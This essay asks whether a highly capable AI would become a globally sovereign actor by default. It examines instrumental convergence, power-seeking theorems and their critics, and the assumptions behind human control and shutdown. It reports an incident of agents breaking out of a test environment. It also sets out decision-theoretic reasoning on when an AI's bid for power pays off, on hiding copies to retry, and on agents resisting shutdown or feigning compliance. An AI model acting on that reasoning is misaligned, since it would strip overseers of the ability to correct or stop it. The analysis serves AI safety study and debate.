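# Would a highly capable AI become a globally sovereign actor by default?

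## What it would mean for an AI to be globally sovereign by default

Since the early years of computing, some scientists and philosophers have argued that a capable enough artificial intelligence would escape its makers' control and become more powerful than any government. The strong form of the claim is that this would happen by default, meaning it is the expected outcome unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it and succeeds. The argument draws on decision theory, computer engineering, economics and politics, and a reader can accept one part while rejecting the next.

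### Agents, weights and compute

An AI agent is a system that pursues an objective over many steps by acting through tools, accounts or machines. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example that a program that carries out a hack itself is more of an agent than a chatbot that advises a human hacker. CSET found no agreed definition of "agent", so it listed four characteristics of more agentic systems: more complex goals, more complex environments, independent planning, and direct action in the virtual or physical world. *AI Agent Governance*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), emphasises how little explicit instruction an agent needs about how to reach its goal.

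An AI system's capability is separate from its autonomy, which is how much it is allowed to do alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. A company can require a person to approve every step a brilliant model takes, or let a mediocre one run unattended all night.

The agent runs on a trained model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who wants to run the model elsewhere has to copy that file, and so would an AI trying to leave its developer's machines. The weights do nothing until they run on compute, the specialised chips and data centres also used for training. Dean Ball (2026), an AI policy writer, observes in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* that large language models are nearly unique among software because each running copy has a real cost in chips, power and cooling. He thinks this is the only intrinsic limit on how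 far such agents could multiply, and that people would have to devise most of the others. Chips, electricity, money and legal permission are all control points, meaning things a system needs and people can withhold.

### Rogue, self-sovereign, globally sovereign

"Loss of control" is the usual term for what might go wrong, and it has a broad meaning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as a hypothetical state in which a system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treat it as a matter of degree. Answering the present question requires separate names for three conditions.

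| Condition | What defines it | Who can still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogue AI | It acts outside what its developers and users intended or allowed | Often its own developer |
| Self-sovereign agent | It pays for its own operation and persists across machines | No single party, though many acting together might |
| Globally sovereign actor | No person, firm or state can stop or direct it, and it can impose its decisions on all of them | Nobody |

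Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismisses the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. The objection is fair if the word implies rebellion. In the table, it means only that the conduct was unauthorized, which can also result from a badly designed test or a careless instruction.

Ball's example of a rogue system that was not sovereign is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, without human approval, broke out of a test environment and into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's compute throughout, and the agents did not try to copy themselves or find other machines. As a last resort, someone could have physically unplugged the hardware.

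Ball borrows the term "self-sovereign agent" from the computer scientist Dawn Song and her co-authors. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties such an agent must have. The agent works without real-time human oversight. It earns and spends enough to keep itself running without a fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself between infrastructures, which makes it difficult in practice for any one actor to shut it down. It can change its methods as conditions change. The paper describes four levels of progress toward this state, starting with ordinary tools that a sponsor can switch off.

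OpenAI's agents were rogue but not self-sovereign. An agent can also be self-sovereign without being rogue. Ball reports meeting people, some of them well funded, who intend to release self-sustaining agents. An agent that did what they built it to do would be outside everyone's control without having disobeyed anyone. Ball also expects some self-sovereign agents to do lawful and useful work.

That is still very far from global sovereignty, a gap that much of the public discussion overlooks. *Sovereign Agents*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is subtitled "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control". Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarised the worry as agents that never stop, as opposed to agents that go rogue on a task. An agent could run indefinitely without coming close to ruling.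 The agents in Ball's forecast take online piecework, in a market so crowded that pay may fall to subsistence, or turn to theft and extortion. They rent their computers from companies that could refuse them. This puts them in roughly the position of a fugitive with a good income, rather than that of a government.

Ball accepts the second condition but not the third. He considers self-sovereign AI inevitable and compares its arrival to that of a new species in an ecosystem. He does not think human extinction is likely, though he allows that things could go very badly.

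An AI might also become globally sovereign without its weights ever escaping the data centre where it began. Governments could lawfully hand it one power after another until they could no longer take any of them back.

### What "sovereign" means

In political thought, sovereignty combines independence, which means that no outside authority can give the sovereign orders, with supremacy, which means that the sovereign's decisions override everyone else's within its domain. The French jurist Jean Bodin, who gave the concept its classic statement in 1576, defined sovereignty as the absolute and perpetual power of a commonwealth. Modern states have independence and supremacy in a limited form. Iceland, for example, is independent of France and supreme within Iceland, but has no authority in France.

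A globally sovereign actor's domain is the whole world, so its sovereignty is not limited to one part of it. Independence would mean that no state could stop or direct it, and supremacy would mean that it could overrule any state, whether or not it usually did. A self-sovereign agent has much of this independence but no supremacy. An AI could also be the instrument of supremacy without having any independence. If a dictator conquered the world with an obedient AI, the dictator would be the sovereign. That would be a different kind of catastrophe, which the argument about AI sovereignty does not cover.

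State sovereignty is also partly a legal status that other states recognise, but the question here is what an AI could do, whether or not anyone recognised it as sovereign.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "sovereign" differently. *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts possible AI designs by the kind of work they do. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad, long-range aims. These terms describe a system's role rather than its power, so a weak system could be a sovereign, as could one that its makers were able to switch off at any moment, while a system built as an oracle might in principle end up ruling. Bostrom's term "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, is closer to global sovereignty, although a human world government would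 also count as one. *Sovereign Agents* (2026), a paper on decentralised AI that shares its title with the think-tank report, treats sovereignty as a spectrum, where an agent's place depends on the "hardness" of the technical infrastructure that supports it.

### Where the argument came from

In about 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. Turing (1951) suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He pointed to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which people have destroyed their machines for fear of being mastered by them.

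Everything in that passage is about ability. Turing offered no reason why a machine that could take control would do so.

Half a century later, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied one in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume the following year. He reasoned from the mere fact that a system has a goal. Such a system has reason to improve itself, and a self-improving system has reason to make its goals precise and behave like a rational economic agent. Such an agent will, with a few exceptions, protect its goals from alteration, protect itself from harm, and gather resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have them, even if their goals were harmless.

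The shortest version of the argument comes from Omohundro (2016), who wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off. The same reasoning gives a system reasons to acquire resources, copy itself and resist changes to its goal. Omohundro recalls that he expected audiences to ask how to design a safe system, but instead people got to their feet, red in the face. The inference is simple, but its premise is harder to establish, because a real system may not have such a clean and unlimited goal.

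Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence does not guarantee kindness. This thesis is about what is possible and does not show that bad goals are likely. One might well expect training a system for a task to make it more apt to care about that task than about some random alternative. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, notes that this second thesis makes a superintelligent AI's behaviour slightly more predictable, even to someone who does not know its final goal.

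Bostrom's 2014 book added the step from these two theses to world power with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?", he combines this lead with the two theses. He argues that the first superintelligence might be in a position to shape the future, might have goals quite unlike human ones, and would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit.

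The best-known current version is *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. It also argues in steps: AI ability has no ceiling at the human level; AI that far surpasses humans will very likely be goal-oriented; it will very likely have the wrong goals; and building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. The paper concludes that the result would be human extinction, which goes beyond the claim that AI would become globally sovereign, because a globally sovereign AI might leave people alive and might even treat them well.

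### The premises

Put together from these sources, the argument for global sovereignty has five premises.

1. Developers will build highly capable agents and set them to work on long, open-ended tasks.
2. Those agents will have reason to seek power, almost whatever their final goals are.
3. They will be able to obtain the means to persist: a copy of their weights, machines to run it on and money to pay for both.
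4. Human control points will not stop them.
5. Persistence will grow into supremacy.

MIRI supports the first premise with the record of automation and with physics. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go, surpassed every human player within three days of starting from scratch, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. There is also a commercial incentive, since Ball remarks that businesses will pay for some of the traits that would make an agent self-sovereign. Qu and colleagues cite agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run) with little human guidance.

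The second premise is about reasons, and an agent can have a reason that it never acts on. It may also have a stronger reason not to act, for instance because its developers succeeded in training it to accept oversight. The step from "has reason to" to "will" requires the agent to be misaligned, meaning that it has goals or dispositions its developers did not intend and would not want.

The third premise shifts from an AI's motives to its means, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. A system might be able to copy itself but never try, while another might try at every opportunity but fail for lack of funds. The fourth premise is largely about what people own, what they notice and how fast they act.

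The fifth step is the longest, because something can persist for years without coming to rule anything. The Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, was still on large numbers of machines years after a coalition of companies organised against it, but it never acquired authority over anyone. A supporter of the argument will correctly answer that a worm cannot plan, learn or negotiate. It is still unclear how much those abilities would help against opponents who have armies and may have capable AI systems of their own.

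Because the conclusion needs all five premises, its probability is a product:

$$P(\text{sovereignty}) = P(1)\,P(2\mid 1)\,P(3\mid 1,2)\,P(4\mid 1\text{–}3)\,P(5\mid 1\text{–}4).$$

Each term is the chance that a premise holds given that the earlier ones do. Someone who gives every term 90% gets about 59% for the conclusion, while someone who gives every term 80% gets about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the formula covers just this one route to sovereignty, but it shows how people who disagree modestly about each step can disagree greatly about the conclusion.

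However, the more agents there are, the more likely it is that at least one permanently escapes control. If each of a hundred independent systems had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63%. This strengthens premises 3 and 4, where a single success is enough. It supports premise 5 much less, because a hundred escaped agents with different goals might spend their efforts competing with one another.

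### Five assumptions behind human control

Anyone who rejects the fourth premise is confident that people could regain control of a system that had begun to act against their wishes. That confidence depends on the following controllability assumptions, which might be false.

1. The system will accept correction. When its developers tell it to stop, or set about changing its goals, it lets them. Omohundro's chess player is the standard reason for doubt.
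2. It depends on people for money and machines. An agent that can earn, and can hold its earnings in a cryptocurrency wallet that opens to whoever has the key, depends on them less.
3. An escape will be noticed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.
4. The hardware can be found and cut off. This is easy when the weights sit in one company's building. Ball imagines groups of agents spread over dozens of cloud providers.
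5. Someone has both the authority and the will to act in time. The decentralised-AI paper *Sovereign Agents* describes how responsibility for an agent can scatter across the technical layers beneath it, until traditional oversight no longer has a clear target. Ball, for his part, has a very low opinion of how much thought any government has given to the matter.

The five are not equally important. If the first holds, people may never need to search for hardware, although someone must still notice the problem and order a response. If it fails, people must notice the escape, find the machines and act, and failing at any one of these steps may be enough to lose control of the agent. The agent's dependence on people for money and machines mostly gives people more time to respond, which helps only if they are prepared to do so.

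### What "by default" does and does not claim

The phrase "by default" goes back to Omohundro's definition of drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The EA Forum wiki entry *Basic AI drive* describes a drive as something that virtually any AI system would have by default. Calling global sovereignty the default extends the phrase from a system's motives to what happens to the world, and all the premises after the second have to justify that extension.

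To say that an AI would become globally sovereign by default is to say that it would do so unless something prevented it, so the claim can be true even if this never happens. MIRI, which is about as pessimistic as anyone, still maintains that an aggressive enough policy response can avert catastrophe. Ball makes a much stronger claim when he calls self-sovereign agents "inevitable", because he thinks that no regulation would prevent them. The default claim does not specify a date, cover every AI system, or require that a machine be conscious or resent its makers. An agent with a long-range objective could find it rational to hold on to its money, credentials and copies simply because losing them would interfere with that objective.

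The phrase "by default" leaves unclear how much effort counts as special. If the default is a world where developers do no safety training or monitoring and the law does not address AI, the claim is easier to defend, but that is not the world we live in. MIRI's forecast is for superintelligence built with anything like the field's present understanding and methods. Its default therefore includes the safety work that companies already do, which MIRI thinks is not enough. This is the version of the claim that would matter to a government deciding whether to do more.

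The default also depends on the AI's environment. Ball is unsure how much honest trade and how much crime to expect from self-sovereign agents by default, because that depends partly on their incentives, which laws and institutions shape. The same weights may behave differently in a country that lets identifiable, law-abiding agents earn a living than in one that bans all self-sovereign agents.

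## Whether almost any goal makes power worth seeking

The argument's second premise depends on the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals and in many circumstances, so a large share of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He did not list power separately, but later writers have treated it as what the others have in common, since each leaves an agent better able to get what it wants.

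Much of the later dispute is about the word "implying", since a thing can be useful to an agent that never goes after it.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Most of the early support for the thesis came from examples such as Omohundro's chess player. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is a rule for what to do in each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward over time as any policy can. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and an agent with γ close to 1 values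 them almost as much as immediate ones.

They defined the power of a state *s* as the reward that an agent could expect to collect from there if it behaved optimally, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from *s* under the reward function *R*. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control the state it is already in, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

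Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. One switches it off permanently. The other leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the agent can settle permanently in any of them. The agent is patient enough that only the place where it ends up matters. If four different rewards are assigned at random, one to the off state and one to each room, the highest is equally likely to land on any of the four, so an optimal agent takes the hallway three times in four. If each reward is instead a random number between 0 and 1, the average reward is 1/2 for the off state and 3/4 for the best of the three rooms. The hallway gives the agent more power in this sense. With 999 rooms, shutdown would be the best choice only one time in a thousand.

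There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most reward functions" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and list every version made by shuffling its rewards among the states. With four different rewards there are 24 versions, and the hallway is the better choice in 18 of them and the off state in 6. They proved that, whatever the starting reward function, the side with more options is better in at least as many versions as the other side. The proof requires a symmetry in the environment, meaning that relabelling some states turns the possible futures on the smaller side into a part of those on the larger side. The count gives every version equal weight, but they acknowledged that real goals might not be spread so evenly, since designers usually try to specify good ones.

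The best illustration is the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a final state and stays there, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other states. A patient optimal player therefore avoids the ghost under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, including ones unrelated to the usual score. By the same reasoning, a robot crossing a room would tend not to smash a vase straight away, because smashing it removes options.

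The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and its most widely applicable version covers only agents that care solely about long-run average reward. It treats shutdown like any other single state an agent could remain in forever, so a patient optimal robot tends to avoid being switched off for the same reason that it tends not to stay forever on any one spot of floor. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, without proof, that patient optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They said that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

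Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They found that decision procedures tend to seek power if someone can redirect them towards different results by changing a setting such as their goal. Many procedures have this property, including some that learn from experience and never become optimal.

Turner has since come to reject how people used both papers. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he lists them as "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets the thousands of hours spent on such theorems. He blames a confusion about reward. Researchers often say that reinforcement learning produces a system that seeks reward, but in the most useful modern methods the reward is a number that controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. The network may or may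 not end up pursuing what it was rewarded for, so a proof about perfect reward-maximisers does not apply to it without further argument.

### Random agents and larger sets of lotteries

The idea can be stated without rewards. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) uses decision trees with a finite number of outcomes. His agents assign a utility to each outcome and choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. To represent complete ignorance about what an AI wants, he imagines a random agent, whose utilities are drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike. The draw can produce any pattern of utilities, but it almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

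A lottery here is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of another. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries it can choose among by adopting different strategies from there. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when this set is larger.

His Proposition 1 compares two positions, one of which offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. A random agent is more likely, though not certain, to choose the larger set. Suppose the left door leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and the right door to a choice among A, B and C. An agent that likes C best goes right. An agent that likes A or B best can get its favourite through either door, so it tosses a coin. Ignoring ties, each outcome is the favourite a third of the time, so the agent goes right two times in three.

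Proposition 2 is stronger but requires more of the larger set, which must extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Whichever lottery the agent would have picked from the smaller set, it can then improve on it by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that is not wholly indifferent gains from this, and a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to obtain the larger set. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or compute might come close to giving an agent this kind of power, though he admits this involves a good deal of idealisation.

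Survival fits the pattern because a destroyed agent can get only the lottery that follows from doing nothing, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent that learns something can always act as though it had not.

The proofs are elementary, but their conditions are demanding because nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities while opening others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney loosens the definition so that two sets can be compared after relabelling outcomes. This ranks more pairs of options, but Proposition 5 shows that the approach has a limit, since no ranking of all positions can identify, for every pair, which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

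His proof compares two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. For an easily pleased agent, which values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, the veto gives an expected utility of 1 and the boost gives 11/12. For a hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, the veto gives 1/9 and the boost gives 1/4. The two agents therefore disagree about whether the veto or the boost is more powerful, and someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals cannot say which kind of agent it is.

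### When a bid for power pays

The difficulty shrinks if an agent might gain nearly all power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It includes the veto, the boost and every other kind of influence, so no expected-utility maximiser in his framework prefers another position to it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility. He concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may have little predictive value in a world of many powers, where even the strongest has no real chance of it.

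Suppose complete success is worth 1 to the agent, complete failure 0, and the status quo *s*. A bid for power that succeeds with probability *p* has an expected value of *p*, so it is worth making only if *p* is greater than *s*. The agent needs better than a 60% chance of success if the status quo is worth 0.6, and better than 90% if it is worth 0.9. These numbers are only illustrative, but they help show how capability and control each affect the decision.

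Capability mainly raises *p*, the bid's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of success accepts a status quo worth 0.6. If better planning raises its chance to 70%, it makes the bid, although it would still decline if the status quo were worth 0.9. Control points lower *p*. If the bid also needs chips, and people manage to withhold them half the time, the 70% falls to 35% and the agent does better to keep the status quo.

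Failure need not be worth 0, either. If a failed attempt is worth *f*, the condition becomes

$$p>\frac{s-f}{1-f}$$

An agent that could hide a copy of itself and try again later might put *f* at 0.3. With a status quo of 0.6, the chance of success it needs drops from 60% to about 43%. This is one reason to detect an escape quickly, even when the escaped agent looks too weak to do much. Quick detection prevents the second attempt and brings *f* back towards 0.

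Controls sometimes make the status quo worse for the agent, which gives it more reason to seek power. An agent that can pursue its aims lawfully has more to lose from a failed attempt to take power than one that expects its developers to replace its goals next week. If the status quo is worth only 0.1 to the second agent, an 11% chance of success is enough to justify the attempt. Tight control restrains such an agent only as long as it keeps the chance of success very low.

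Whether power is worth seeking depends heavily on the goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* describes an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Its status quo is close to 1, and stopping to hoard resources would only delay the delivery. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would seek power even at terrible odds of success, because the output of one factory is tiny compared with what it could make with a planet. Much of the classic literature on AI takeover assumes an agent of this second sort, and its argument will baffle a reader who pictures the first.

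### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

The calculation assumes that nothing is better for the agent than control of everything, however it comes by that control. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that arguments for catastrophe need an assumption of roughly this strength and have not earned it. He breaks the convergence thesis into three claims:

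- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Many people want some money, far fewer would seriously hurt others to get a lot of it, and hardly anyone wants to run the world. In the calculation, someone like Thorstad ranks success below the status quo, so no probability of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

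Gallow, also a philosopher, separates usefulness from pursuit in much the same way. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take and he might fail anyway. He objects to the common remark that an AI "will be incentivised" to get resources, because it can mean either that having resources would be good for the AI or that trying to get them would be rational. People establish the first claim, which is easier, and then assume the second. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue similarly that a state seeking power need not obliterate all its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

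The formal results easily establish Goal Realization, but little beyond it. Tarsney's propositions concern what agents choose, which is a step towards Goal Pursuit, but they cover only random agents and are most informative where an agent gives up little to gain extra power. He also leaves open when one agent's power reduces another's. It doesn't always do so. If very deferential friends order a pizza together, each has absolute power over the toppings, because the others will go along with any suggestion. Thorstad objects that the theorem of Turner and colleagues is about avoiding shutdown, and that an agent can want to stay on without wanting to disempower anybody. An agent that hoped to save the whales would have the same reason to stay on and keep its options open.

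The gap is real, but it is narrower for global sovereignty, which need not be a catastrophe. Concern for human welfare is the main thing that stops the agent in the bank-robbery example, but it would not necessarily stop an AI from taking control of every state. It might even encourage an AI to do so if people were governing themselves badly. To rule out sovereignty, the AI would have to object to ruling people, or at least to ruling them without their consent.

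### Does a random agent want resources at all?

Gallow concedes a lot to believers in convergence by supposing that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. In a one-off decision between any two courses of action, his way of drawing desires makes Sia equally likely to prefer either one, so she is no more likely to prefer a plan to seize resources than a plan to leave them alone.

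He does find that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The third bias need not favour survival. Suppose Sia can play Russian roulette or take a safe option that ends the game, and each time she survives a round she gets the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with pulling the trigger, so a random Sia who picks a plan and sticks to it will probably pull it.

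A commenter on the draft objected that Gallow's models leave out the relevant actions, because people gather resources to be better placed later and a one-off decision has no later stage. The commenter imagined an agent that can adjust the world slightly at each of a million steps and can improve its technology early on, so that every later adjustment has a larger effect. The commenter thought agents with almost any goal would improve the technology first. Gallow answered that his result does extend to sequences if Sia chooses a complete plan at the outset, because any one plan is then as likely to be better than another as to be worse. He said he had no idea which plans random desires would favour in the commenter's world, since the power-seeking plans are more numerous but also less predictable.

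The commenter accepted the proof but denied that it answered the question, which is whether the best plan is likely to *begin* with better technology. Comparing two particular plans cannot settle that.

Gallow and the commenter are each right about the question they address. In the fork with three rooms, any single room beats the off state half the time, as Gallow's result requires. But the best of the four options is a room three times in four, because three of the four are rooms. Comparing plans in pairs hides this advantage, which belongs to the step that the plans leading to the rooms share. On this point the commenter has the stronger argument, and the bias Gallow himself found towards choices that leave more choices open is much the same effect.

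His point about costs is harder to answer. Some people have told him that a superintelligence could acquire resources at so little cost that it might as well do so. But a cost is something an agent does not want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about what the AI wants. An AI that loves calculating the digits of π, for example, might not want to stop to acquire resources.

Thorstad has a more damaging objection to counting reward functions. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour entering it. With nine kinds of dream and three rooms, for instance, the highest reward falls on a dream nine times in twelve, so the three-to-one odds now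 favour harmlessness.

Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then there would be a remarkably easy way to make AI safe. More plausibly, they could reply that any intelligent agent would regard the nine dreams as nearly the same. But it might equally regard some of the rooms as nearly the same, in which case the original three-to-one odds depended partly on how someone drew the diagram. The outside world does seem to contain more differences worth caring about than any dream does, but that is a judgement about what agents care about, not a result of counting.

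### What a model's moral understanding proves

Developers could unintentionally produce an agent that cares too little about people. They sometimes reward the wrong thing. One system, trained to minimize the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations it was trained on. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

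Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen, but points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but to conclude that a system would disempower humanity, we need some reason to expect enormous errors. He finds that the examples mostly involve very simple systems.

Thorstad thinks language models are less prone to this because they understand instructions and morality well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run its trials faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting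 everyone with tumours, it said no, because its purpose would be to save lives and end suffering.

The model's answer is good evidence against one traditional fear, that a machine will do something monstrous because it misunderstands an order. It is much weaker evidence about motives, because a model can describe the right behaviour and still act differently. The model was also answering a hypothetical question, in a conversation where it had no power to gain and no task that the tumours would have helped it finish.

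Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would hardly serve its goals by telling them so. A model that cared about people and a well-informed model that did not would therefore both give the reassuring answer, so the answer does little to distinguish them. Moral understanding can also serve either kind of model, because knowing why people would object to an action helps an agent the same way whether it wants to avoid the action or take it without provoking resistance. Only experiments can show what models actually do when power would help them finish a task, which is better evidence than what they say they would do.

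Still, a system that learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and then from people's ratings of its answers, would probably acquire some inclination towards human values as well as knowledge of them. This argument depends on how training works, which the theorems do not cover.

### Whether trained goals resemble random ones

These writers treat an AI's goals as random to represent ignorance about them, not because they believe developers choose goals at random. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI agents are anything close to random, and Gallow grants the assumption only for the sake of argument.

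Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes at length, give an example of how counting can mislead. They consider a neural network trained on a sample of four-digit addition problems. Among the functions that get the sample right, those that get most other sums wrong outnumber those that add correctly by a factor too large for ordinary software to compute. The network still learns to add, although counting the functions would lead one to expect it to memorise its examples and fail on other sums. Training does not pick at random from the functions that fit the data, so the number of goals that would make an AI seek power is a poor guide to how often training will produce such a goal.

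That example was aimed at the claim that ordinary training will tend to produce schemers, AIs that feign good behaviour while they wait for a chance to pursue other ends, but it applies equally to power-seeking. Thorstad illustrates the point with a person who helps an old lady across the street. The person could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and most ways of reassigning the person's values among those four options would favour a crime. Yet nobody would infer that she was lucky to escape harm. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of reassignments that favour a crime without putting her in any more danger.

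These objections defeat the inference that because most possible goals make power useful, this AI's goal probably does too. They do not show that trained goals are safe, because a goal can be very far from random and still make power useful, and may even do so more reliably than a random goal would. Companies want agents that finish long projects and find ways round obstacles, and money, access and continued operation almost always help with that kind of work. If training rewards an agent for results on thousands of such tasks, the agent could plausibly learn a general habit of acquiring the means to get results.

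Turner's sceptical essay is about models that learn to predict text and are then lightly adjusted using human feedback. He expressly excludes systems that people deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. When a commenter asked about very long reinforcement learning in rich environments where reward depends on outcomes, he agreed that this might be very unwise. "You train for agency, you might well get agency", he wrote, possibly of a kind that is broad in scope. It was still not obvious to him that this would lead to doom by default. But such training is much closer than text prediction to the argument's first premise, which describes an agent that developers build for long, open-ended work.

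The most important difference between random and trained agents may be their attitudes toward power itself. An agent could be averse to seeking power and decline to do so even when power would serve its other goals. Tarsney thinks this possibility probably makes little difference to his weaker results, because under complete ignorance an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, and the two roughly cancel. There is no reason to expect them to cancel in trained agents, because developers want the aversion and can reward it, for example by penalizing an agent whenever it takes credentials that its task does not require. But such a penalty might teach the agent either to leave those credentials alone or to take them only when no one is checking, and its record in training could look the same either way.

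Tarsney also observes that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He is surely right, but the default claim needs a higher probability, and decision theory alone gives little support even for 50/50. The theorems explain why an agent with large, open-ended goals and no contrary disposition would find near-absolute power attractive. How often developers will produce such an agent depends on what their training methods instil, and in particular on whether they can instil a willingness to be switched off that lasts as the agent becomes more capable.

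## Whether a capable system can be built to accept being switched off

The first controllability assumption is that a system will accept correction, but Omohundro's chess player has a reason not to. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to design an agent that lacks this reason but still does useful work. Most of their results are theorems about idealised agents. These theorems show which combinations of properties are possible, but not which ones training will produce.

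### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action, and can take it immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

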